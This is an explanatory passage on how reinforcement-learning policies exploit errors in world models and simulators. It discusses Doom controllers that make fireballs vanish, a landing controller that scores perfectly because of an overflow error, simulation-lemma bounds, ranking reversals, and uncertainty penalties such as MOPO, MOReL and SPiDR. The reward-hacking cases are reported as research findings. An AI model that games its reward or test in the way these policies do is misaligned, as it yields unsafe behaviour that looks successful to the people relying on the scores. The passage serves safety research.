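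These gains are in task success, and the training did not separately penalize unsafe behavior. Training policies in a video model requires a more accurate model than ranking them does. If the model wrongly shows a missed grasp as a success for every policy, the ranking may still be correct. But a policy trained in that model is rewarded for the missed grasp and learns to repeat it.

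## Why optimization finds a model's errors

Model exploitation happens because training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that depends on the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment is an early example.

### Fireballs that never arrive

In this version of Doom, monsters across the room throw fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives. A game stops after 2,100 steps, about a minute, and the agent solves the task if it survives more than 750 steps on average.

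Ha and Schmidhuber trained the model on 10,000 rollouts of random play, as in their car racing experiment, but also trained it to predict whether the agent dies. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to tune the controller's 1,088 parameters inside the model.

In early experiments, the agent learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some rollouts. In others, a fireball began to form and the agent's movements made it disappear. No movement does this in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it reaches states unlike those in the recordings, and the model's predictions are wrong in those states. Their controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that pushed the model into a convenient state.

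Their main defence was randomness. The model gives probabilities for different next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how the program picks among them. At 1 it follows the model's probabilities, at low values it nearly always picks a likely frame, and above 1 it picks unlikely frames more often. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game:

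| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with almost perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. The best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

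At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so the agent doesn't need a trick to survive. At higher temperatures they do fire, and the random variation makes it hard for any trick to suppress the fireballs reliably. Too much randomness makes the model so difficult that the agent learns less, although the controller trained at 1.30 had more consistent real scores than the one trained at 1.15, with a standard deviation of 139 compared with 556.

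Ha and Schmidhuber could not have chosen the best temperature from the scores in the model, because the highest score there came from 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. They found that 1.15 was best only by running all five controllers in the real game, where, unlike on a robot, failure does no damage.

### A perfect landing with enormous force

Training can also exploit errors in physics simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of this from the researchers involved. In one account, Robert Feldt used artificial evolution in 1997 to design software that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the braking pressure on the drums. The software needs to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft,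 the hook, the cable or the pilot.

Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator had an overflow error. When a controller braked hard enough, the force exceeded the largest number the program could store and rolled over to zero. The program then recorded no stress on the pilot, so the most violent braking earned a perfect score on that measure.

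A policy can also make the simulator less accurate. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer parts. Evolution produced robots with only a few parts, whose bottoms sank into the ground between the large steps. The simulator pushed them back out with a strong corrective force, and the robots used this free energy to vibrate across the floor.

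These examples and the Doom controller all came from evolutionary algorithms, but other methods have the same problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 further cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many from reinforcement learning.

Feldt found the error because his results were too good to believe. An exploit that raised the score by only 5 percent would have looked like ordinary progress.

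### Searching harder makes the best score less reliable

Optimization can find a model's errors even when the model is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 policies would all score 50 in reality, and the model's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will typically be about 66, so an engineer who picks that policy expects 66 and gets 50. With only ten policies and an equally accurate model, the highest estimate would typically be about 58, because a smaller search is less likely to include a large overestimate.

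Reinforcement learning adjusts one policy many times, so its errors aren't independent as they are in this example. Each adjustment still moves the policy toward higher estimated reward, so the effect is similar. It also moves the policy away from the behaviour in the recordings. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that errors in imagined training build up along the policy's own rollouts. A model that isn't updated fails most often in states that only the updated policy visits. The system World-VLA-Loop therefore feeds rollouts of the updated policy back into the model's training. On a real machine this would require more real trials, as with Dreamer.

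### How small errors add up

Running one policy from the same starting state in reality and in the model shows how errors build up over time. The largest one-step error, δ, is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states at any step. If a foot really slips 5 percent of the time and the model predicts 4 percent, the error at that step is 0.01.

After one step, the two sets of probabilities agree on at least 1 − δ of the total. The next step preserves at least 1 − δ of that agreement, and so on. After *t* steps they still agree on at least:

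$$(1-\delta)^t$$

With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed agreement is 90 percent after 10 steps, 61 percent after 50 and 37 percent after 100.

The next question is how much this can change the policy's total reward. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is that the part in agreement earns the same in both and the rest earns 1 per step in one and nothing in the other. Adding up the discounted differences gives:

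$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\delta)^t\big) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version, which requires far more accuracy, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their condition limits the error in every transition probability and gets stricter as the number of states grows. For 1,000 states, 100 steps and a tolerance of 1 point out of 100, each probability must be accurate to about 10⁻¹⁴, ignoring a constant factor. Their algorithm gets its accuracy by trying every action many times in a state before treating that state as known, which on a physical machine would include the harmful actions.

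Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the version above and showed that no smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions. Their full result also allows an error of up to *e_R* in the predicted reward:

$$|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

Here *V^π* is the policy's value in reality and *V̂^π* is its value in the model. Reality and the model must share the same states, actions and discount factor, and δ must hold for every state. Lobel and Parr define the error as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which equals 2δ, so their formula uses half that sum where this one uses δ.

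When the model predicts rewards correctly, the bound is easier to read in terms of the effective horizon, *h* = 1/(1 − γ):

$$B = \frac{h(h-1)\,\delta}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

With an effective horizon of 100, the largest possible total is 100. An error of 0.01 allows a difference of about 50, and an error of 0.0001 allows about 1. The older formula in common use has only the numerator of this fraction. For an error of 0.05, it gives 495, which is meaningless because the total can't exceed 100, while the new bound gives 83. According to Lobel and Parr, the older proofs count the same probability as going wrong again at every step.

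Lobel and Parr show that the bound is tight with a two-state example. The agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, which it can never leave. In reality, the agent has a small chance δ of falling into the second state at each step, but the model omits this chance. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100, the model predicts a total reward of 100, while the agent actually gets about 50. The example matters for safety because the worst case comes from a small error about something irreversible.

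The bound *B* limits how much a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in the real environment. A policy chosen by training in the model can fall short of the best policy by up to 2*B*, because the model may undervalue the best policy by *B* and overvalue the chosen one by *B*.

The same bound applies to the safety cost if the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the real budget is 2 and the effective horizon is 100. With an error of 0.0001, a policy that stays below a cost of 1 in the model is sure to meet the real budget. With an error of 0.01, even a policy with zero cost in the model could have a real cost of 50.

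### When a model reverses a ranking

As with video models, wrong scores matter less if the policies stay in the right order. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by rankings. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

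For example, a slow gait might earn a reward of 80 in reality and a fast one 60, because the fast one sometimes causes a fall. If the model underestimates the risk of falling, it might predict 82 for the slow gait and 90 for the fast one. Training in the model would then replace the better gait with the worse one.

The main theorem is that almost every imperfect model has such a pair. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and these probabilities can be adjusted gradually. For any policy, one direction of adjustment raises the real score fastest, and one raises the model's score fastest. If these directions differ, some small adjustment raises the model's score and lowers the real one. The policies before and after that adjustment form a reversed pair.

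A model can avoid this only if the two directions match at every setting. The paper proves that the model's ranking of all policies then matches their true ranking exactly. The proof also shows that if the directions match throughout even a small region of settings, they match everywhere. So a model with any mistake in its ranking has reversed pairs in every region, however small. The theorem excludes models that give every policy the same score, since those don't rank anything.

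Limiting training to good policies doesn't help, because reversed pairs also exist among nearly optimal policies. Policies that are nearly optimal in the model may still perform very differently in reality. Limiting training to a short list of policies rules out small adjustments to a policy, so the theorem no longer applies. But the paper finds no simple condition that guarantees a safe model for such a list.

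### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also examines when a model can avoid large ones. It sets a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

The simulation lemma gives the answer. For a reversal of that size, the model's errors on the two policies have to add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most *B*, so no such reversal can happen if *B* is at most ε. Setting *B* equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

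$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The last column of the table assumes a robot that acts 50 times a second.

| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon in steps | Safe horizon in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 2 seconds |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 20 seconds |

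Looking ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. An engineer with a poor model could instead lower the discount factor to shorten the horizon, but a robot that looks 0.2 seconds ahead will give little weight to a fall two seconds away. Practical methods often keep imagined rollouts short or penalize uncertain predictions.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. A tolerance of 1 becomes a smaller fraction of the largest possible total as the horizon grows. If the engineer instead accepts reversals of up to 10 percent of that total, an error of 0.01 still allows only about 12 steps, but an error of 0.0001 allows about 1,100.

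Even a tolerance of 1 can be too loose for irreversible harm. With an effective horizon of 101, destroying the robot at the start loses about 101 points, so a policy with a 1 percent chance of doing so loses only about 1 point on average. The model could rank that policy above a harmless one without exceeding the tolerance, so destroying the robot needs its own safety penalty.

### What the theorem means for real models

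The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and actions, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. Continuous values also cause a practical problem for δ. If a foot lands at exactly 10.00 cm and the model predicts exactly 10.01 cm, the prediction and the outcome don't overlap, so the error is 1, the largest possible, even though the difference is harmless. Lobel and Parr mention other work that measures error by distance, which suits smooth motion better.

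δ is also hard to measure for a learned model, because it is the worst error over every state and action. Benchmarks such as WorldOracle report average accuracy on recorded tasks, which can hide a large error in a rare state. If the model is missing a single hazard, δ can be close to 1, which makes the safe horizon about two steps for a tolerance of 1.

Worst-case bounds can also exaggerate the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with the actual reversals in small examples with three states, an effective horizon of 10 and policies described by a single number. In two exploitable examples, the bound allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52 points, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points. In another example, the model mixed 30 percent pure chance into the true probabilities and still ranked all these policies correctly.

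The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will choose the worse policy of the two. In Doom, the controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model, although that model surely also had reversed pairs. Experiments would have to measure how often training picks the worse policy and how much performance that loses.

Liu and colleagues tested several versions of a robot policy, saved at different points in its training, in video world models and in a physics simulator. Two of the world models overestimated success, especially for the weakest versions. This made good and bad policies look more alike, so small errors can more easily reverse their ranking. Results from the corrected model, described earlier, were closer to the simulator's. However, the test compared only a few versions of one policy, and training in a model searches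 through many more.

### Repairing a model with human judgements

Engineers can also try to correct the errors that training would exploit. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of short clips from the model and asking which is more realistic. The question has to be about realism because a person judging success might prefer a clip in which a simulated robot reaches its goal quickly by passing through a wall, and that preference would reinforce the error.

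ReQueST, described earlier, uses people's answers to learn a reward. RENEW uses them to change the transition model itself. For each clip σ, it adds up how likely the model considers each transition:

$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^A \text{ preferred to } \sigma^B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^A)-\ell(\sigma^B))}}$$

Here *T̂* is the model's transition probability. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the clips that people prefer. To avoid questions about what the model already predicts well, RENEW trains three versions of it and mostly selects states where their predictions differ (ensemble disagreement).

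The researchers tested RENEW on mazes, starting with models trained on 500 recorded moves per version. The table shows the percentage of moves each model predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

| Maze size | Original model | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
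| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which many moves are irreversible, 100,000 comparisons about randomly chosen states made the original model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced the model's error by about a third. Choosing questions by disagreement, as RENEW does, doesn't always help. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, it did worse than random choice when each question compared two predictions, but better when each question ranked eight.

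In these tests, a program with access to the true game gave every answer instead of a person, and it made no mistakes. Each comparison also provides little information. When training a model from scratch, the researchers needed about a million comparisons to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded moves. Using that many comparisons may still be worthwhile where recording another thousand moves would be dangerous.

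RENEW is meant for errors that people can easily see, such as a robot passing through a wall. People are unlikely to notice that a simulated floor has slightly too much grip, but that could be enough to make a real robot fall.

The tests measured prediction accuracy, and the researchers didn't train a policy in the repaired models to see whether it still exploited them. The repaired models are also still far less accurate than the safe horizon requires. In a maze where each move has one definite result, a wrong prediction means a one-step error of at least 0.5. With a tolerance of 1, one such mistake anywhere in the maze reduces the safe horizon to less than two and a half steps.

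## Penalizing actions whose outcome is uncertain

Engineers can't list all of a model's errors in advance, but they can often find where its predictions are unreliable by building several models and comparing them. During training, an approach called pessimism lowers an action's score when its outcome is uncertain, so a policy gains less by relying on an error. The main techniques date from 2018 to 2020 and were designed for learned models. A 2025 method, SPiDR, applies pessimism to physics simulators and a safety budget.

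### Several models instead of one

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots inside learned models. When they used a single model, a policy's predicted score could rise while its score in the actual task fell. The usual safeguards against overfitting weren't enough, because they check a model on fresh data of the same kind as its training data, while policy training leads the robot toward states for which there is little data.

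Their remedy was an ensemble of neural networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. At each step of an imagined rollout, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state, so behavior that works in only one network soon fails. The program also checks regularly whether the policy is improving in more than 70 percent of the networks. If it isn't, training soon pauses and the agent collects new data. Policies trained with 5, 10 or 20 networks did better than policies trained with one. Averaging the networks' predictions was less reliable, and on one task the policy still overfitted to the average.

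*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) separates two kinds of uncertainty. One is randomness that no amount of data removes, such as the slight differences in how a robot's steps land on gravel. The other comes from a lack of data, as when the robot walks on a surface missing from its recordings, and more recordings would reduce it. Each of the five networks predicts a bell curve whose width represents the randomness, while disagreement between the networks represents the lack of data. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted width can be arbitrary for inputs unlike the training data.

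### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined an ensemble with a limit on how long errors can build up. In their method, MBPO, each imagined rollout starts from a state the agent has actually visited and lasts only a few steps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful.

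Their first worst-case bound, taken literally, implied that the best rollout length was zero steps, which means not using the model at all. They justified short rollouts by measuring how fast the model's errors grew as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour, and found that the errors grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data. With short rollouts, the policies' scores in the models tended to be lower than their real scores, whereas model exploitation would have made them higher.

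MBPO speeds up learning, but like Dreamer, it doesn't remove dangerous trial and error, because the agent keeps acting in its real environment to collect data. It also relies on a critic to account for dangers beyond each short rollout.

### Subtracting the doubt from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to learn only from existing recordings. Since the agent can't correct the model by collecting new data, they reduced the reward wherever the model might be wrong:

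$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* estimates the model's error for an action, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If *u* is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's score in the penalized model can't exceed its real score. Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy's real score is at least any other policy's real score minus twice that other policy's total penalty. A policy that imitates the recordings should have a small penalty, so MOPO should do about as well as whoever made the recordings.

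The λ that guarantees this can be very large. It is 99 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the effective horizon is 100 steps. If the model assigns 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next states, the penalty is 0.99, almost the largest reward possible in one step. In practice, engineers choose λ by trial and error.

The error estimate has no guarantee either. Yu and colleagues used the width of the widest bell curve that any network in the ensemble predicted, which can be arbitrarily far from the data. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), later researchers tried other measures in MOPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical penalty in such methods as ensemble disagreement.

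A policy trained with the penalty can still outperform the recordings it learned from. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. When scored for the new task, the best recording reached 1,809, training without a penalty reached 2,971 on average, and training with MOPO's penalty reached 4,017. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied a similar penalty to policies for real robots.

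### An imaginary failure state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, drew a hard border instead. Their program compares the predictions of four networks and finds the largest difference between any two:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

If this difference exceeds a threshold, the program treats the action as unfamiliar. The imagined rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays permanently and loses κ (kappa) points per step. With κ = 1 and an effective horizon of 100, one unfamiliar action loses the agent 99 points. The policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar actions as if they would destroy the robot.

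MOPO allows a policy to take a few uncertain actions and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first one. A variant in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout with zero further reward instead of a large negative one. This discourages the policy from taking uncertain actions only if continuing would have earned more than zero.

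Kidambi and colleagues found that policies trained without the failure state got worse on three of four simulated robots after a few hundred updates. Adding the failure state made training stable, and the score in the model never rose far above the real one. An engineer could therefore use the model score as a cautious estimate of real performance, which was impossible with the Doom controllers.

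### Why simulated cost can be too low

MOPO and MOReL change the reward, so in MOPO a large enough reward can still make an action with an uncertain outcome worthwhile. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the penalty to the safety cost, which has its own limit. It also uses randomized physics simulators instead of learned networks.

Plain domain randomization can produce a policy that exceeds its safety budget even when every simulator is almost right. Suppose an agent has two actions, each of which leads either to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, or to a state with neither. In all the simulators, action A leads to the costly state 55 percent of the time and action B 50 percent. In reality, the chances are 60 and 55 percent. If the budget allows 55 percent, training picks A because it yields more reward and appears to be exactly within budget. On the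 real machine, A exceeds the budget and only B is safe.

As and colleagues then limit how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one, using a relative of the simulation lemma:

$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_C(\pi;\xi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\, D_W(\hat p_\xi, p^*)(s,a)\Big]$$

The first term is the average cost across the simulators ξ, which plain domain randomization keeps within budget. The second adds an allowance for error, averaged over the states and actions the policy encounters in simulation. *D_W* is the distance between the simulated next state and the real one, so a foot that lands a tenth of a millimetre off counts as a small error. *L_C* is the most the future cost can change per unit change in the state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon.

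If the program adds the largest such error across all the simulators to the cost of every step, a policy that meets the budget in training also meets it in reality. But nobody can calculate *D_W* without data from the real machine. SPiDR replaces it with the variance of the next-state predictions from *n* simulators:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big), \qquad \tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a)$$

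The sum covers every number in the state, such as each joint angle and speed. Training then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a set of simulators with different physical properties, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. In each one, the policy chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost *c*.
3. A further group of *n* simulators predicts the next state from the same starting state and action.
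4. The program computes the variance *v* of those predictions and records *c* + λ*v* as the cost.
5. The rollout continues from the next state in step 2.
6. An ordinary algorithm for safety budgets trains the policy on these rollouts, with the penalized cost in place of the original.

### One action's penalized cost

Suppose a toy car is approaching a bend and can turn hard or gently. Four simulators with different tyre grip predict its forward and sideways speed a moment later, in metres per second:

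| Prediction | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Simulator 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard turn, forward speed | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Hard turn, sideways speed | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Gentle turn, forward speed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0025 |
| Gentle turn, sideways speed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The values in the first row average 1.3. Their squared differences from that average are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The hard turn's total variance is 0.07. The car hits nothing, so the original cost is 0. With λ = 10, the hard turn's penalized cost is 0 + 10 × 0.07 = 0.7, and the gentle turn's is 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025.

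With a budget of 5, ignoring discounting, the policy can make seven hard turns or 200 gentle ones. It can still turn hard where the reward justifies it, but not all the time.

### Trials on a car and a four-legged robot

Yarden As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving the arena, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range, where the legs can hit each other and cause a fall or damage. The researchers ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1.

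Plain domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines, while SPiDR stayed within it. On the Go1, the two methods followed commands about equally well. On the car, SPiDR also did the task better, because it drove more slowly and so didn't overshoot the target.

Simpler precautions failed on the car task. Setting the simulated budget to zero didn't keep the real cost within the limit, partly because the algorithm couldn't find a zero-cost policy. In a simulated version of the task, widening the throttle setting's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomization safe.

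The researchers also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a method that gives extra weight to possible transition models with high costs (Queeney and Benosman, 2023, *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*). On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. But RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings and no domain randomization, which As and colleagues think explains most of its failures. The result is therefore weak evidence against RAMU's way of handling uncertainty.

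With only one simulator in the comparison, the variance is always zero and SPiDR becomes ordinary domain randomization. In tests with 1 to 128 simulators on three simulated tasks, policies met the limit on all three when there were at least eight simulators. Using up to 32 added little training time.

These trials show that the penalty can prevent real violations, but engineers still have to choose λ. As and colleagues first picked a range of values that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. On the real robot, they started with the largest value and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting value is high enough, and simulation alone can't confirm that. The budget also limits only the average cost, and a few dozen runs can't rule out a rare accident.

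### When every simulator makes the same mistake

Suppose a loose cable lies across the race car's track, and none of the eight simulators includes it. They all predict that the car will drive straight on at 1.3 metres per second. The variance is zero, so the penalized cost is also zero, even if the real car flips over. Both would still be zero with a hundred more simulators that omit the cable.

The omission violates an assumption that As and colleagues call a "mild sim-to-real gap". For every state and action, the real next-state probabilities must be close to the average of the simulators' probabilities. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that the following holds with high probability:

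$$\max_{\xi} D_W \;\le\; C_1\,v + C_2\,\varepsilon + R_n$$

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest gap that the assumption allows, *C*₁ and *C*₂ don't depend on the variance, and *R_n* is the error from comparing only *n* simulators. Adding simulators shrinks *R_n*, but the error from a missing cable is part of ε, which the variance doesn't measure. If what really happens is impossible in every simulator, the gap is infinite by the proof's measure, and the guarantee no longer applies.

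A second assumption is that the predictions differ by at least a minimum amount everywhere, and perfect agreement violates that too. Real machines are noisy, so As and colleagues consider this a mild requirement. But noise that is the same everywhere penalizes every action equally, so it doesn't steer the car away from the cable.

Their own two-action example has the same problem. All its simulators share one error, so the predictions vary only by chance. If the two possible next states are one unit apart, the variance is about 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.248 for the unsafe action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the safe one. The penalty is therefore slightly larger for the safe action, though it can still help by using up part of the budget.

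Learned ensembles can share errors too. The networks of Kurutach and colleagues all learned from the same recordings, so they may be wrong in the same way about a danger that the recordings lack. In their conference poster, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic", which is a fair description because it finds errors caused by thin data or by properties the engineers varied, but can miss what all the models leave out.

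An effect missing from every training simulator doesn't always cause a failure. In one simulated test, the training simulators all used a simplified car without the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. The properties that varied between training simulators probably made their predictions differ most during fast driving, when tyre forces also matter, so the penalty discouraged fast driving even though no training simulator modelled those forces. Slowing down would help less with a hazard unrelated to speed, such as a hot surface.

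### Training for the worst case

Robust constrained training is an older approach that replaces the average over simulators with the worst one. If *U* is the set of transition models that the engineers consider possible, the problem becomes:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{p\in U} J_R(\pi;p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p\in U} J_C(\pi;p) \le d$$

The policy now has to stay within budget in every model in the set. This rules out the policy in the earlier ten-floors example, which passed on average but fell on the slippery floor.

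Finding the worst model is difficult because it changes whenever the policy does. Some methods train a second program, an adversary, to disturb the robot as harmfully as possible. RAMU avoids this search by giving more weight to higher-cost possibilities at each step. A simplified version for the ten floors would average only the two highest costs, 10 and 0. Their average, 5, exceeds the budget of 2, so the policy still fails.

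*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU with a stricter method that guards against worst-case transitions. The stricter method met the safety limit in 87 percent of the test environments, compared with 80 percent for RAMU, but RAMU earned slightly more reward. Both methods protect only against possibilities that the engineers included in *U*, so neither protects against a cable if no model in *U* contains one.

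### The price of pessimism

Penalizing uncertainty can make a policy avoid a safe and valuable action. As and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty rules out some policies that would be safe in reality, although performance fell only slightly in most of their tests. Kidambi and colleagues note that MOReL can treat an action as unfamiliar even when the model predicts its outcome correctly, because MOReL cannot confirm the prediction.

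The loss can be much larger. In one of MOPO's tests on Hopper, half the recordings came from an expert policy. On a scale where the expert scores 100, simple imitation scored 112, training in the model without a penalty 56, and MOPO 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings contain it. In medicine, a policy that avoids an effective dose because few recorded patients received it gives future patients a worse treatment.

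Avoiding an action also means learning nothing about it. If a delivery robot never crosses wet grass because its simulators predict different amounts of grip, its recordings will never show whether crossing is safe, and the next version of the policy will face the same penalty. Kurutach and colleagues suggested instead sending the agent where the models differ, to collect data that can resolve the disagreement. On a real machine, this carries the same risk as Ha and Schmidhuber's similar proposal.

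Engineers can sometimes reduce the uncertainty without trying the full action, for example by dragging a weighted foot across the grass to measure its grip. As and colleagues propose combining SPiDR with cautious exploration on the real machine. Without new measurements or real trials, the penalty stays the same whether the grass is dangerous or safe.

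## Hazards the simulator leaves out

The loose cable on the race track is an example of a more general problem. No amount of practice in a simulator can reveal a hazard that the simulator omits, because the practice would look the same whether or not the hazard existed in reality.

### Two yards and one simulator

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot to cross a loading yard. A steel plate covers a deep pit in the middle, and the simulator treats the plate as solid ground. The engineers checked the simulator against recordings of the real robot and found no errors, but in those recordings the robot always drove around the plate. Two real yards fit everything they know:

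- In yard A, the plate is bolted down, and crossing it saves the robot a minute.
- In yard B, the plate is loose, and a robot that crosses it falls into the pit and breaks beyond repair.

The training program runs the same simulator whichever yard is real, so it generates the same rollouts and, apart from chance, the same policy. Crossing the plate saves time in the simulator, so the robot learns to cross the one place where nobody checked the simulator's predictions.

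Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why more practice doesn't help:

$$\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(A\mid D)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(D\mid B)}{P(D\mid A)}$$

Here *D* is all the simulated experience. The last fraction is the probability of that experience in one yard divided by its probability in the other. Since the simulator produces the experience without any contact with the yard, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. An engineer who starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that the plate is loose should still think so after a billion rollouts.

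Only information from outside the simulator can distinguish the yards. It may be prior knowledge. For example, an engineer who has seen plates come loose can add a loose plate to the simulator or forbid the robot to cross. It may also be real data, such as an inspection of the bolts or a record of an accident in another yard.

The company can also make the robot avoid actions that nobody has tried in reality, without finding out whether the plate is solid. This protects the robot in yard B but adds an unnecessary minute to each trip in yard A until someone checks the plate. The robot has to judge what is unfamiliar from real recordings, as MOReL does, because simulators that all treat the plate as solid would all predict a safe crossing. Alarms that run while a robot is in use depend on a similar comparison with real recordings.

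### What remains after simulation removes 99 percent

If a machine without simulated training caused serious harm once every 10,000 hours, it would cause 1,000 harmful events over 10 million hours of use. If simulated training prevented 99 percent of those events, ten would remain. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would reach 10 million hours in about 11 months.

Preventing 990 serious events is a large benefit. Whether further training can prevent the last ten depends on what causes them:

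$$\text{expected harmful events} = T\big[(1-f)\,\lambda_{\text{modelled}} + \lambda_{\text{omitted}}\big]$$

*T* is the hours of use, each λ is the number of harmful events per hour from one kind of hazard, and *f* is the share of the modelled harm that training removes. Better training can raise *f* toward 1. If all ten events come from omitted hazards, *f* is already 1 and more training won't prevent any of them.

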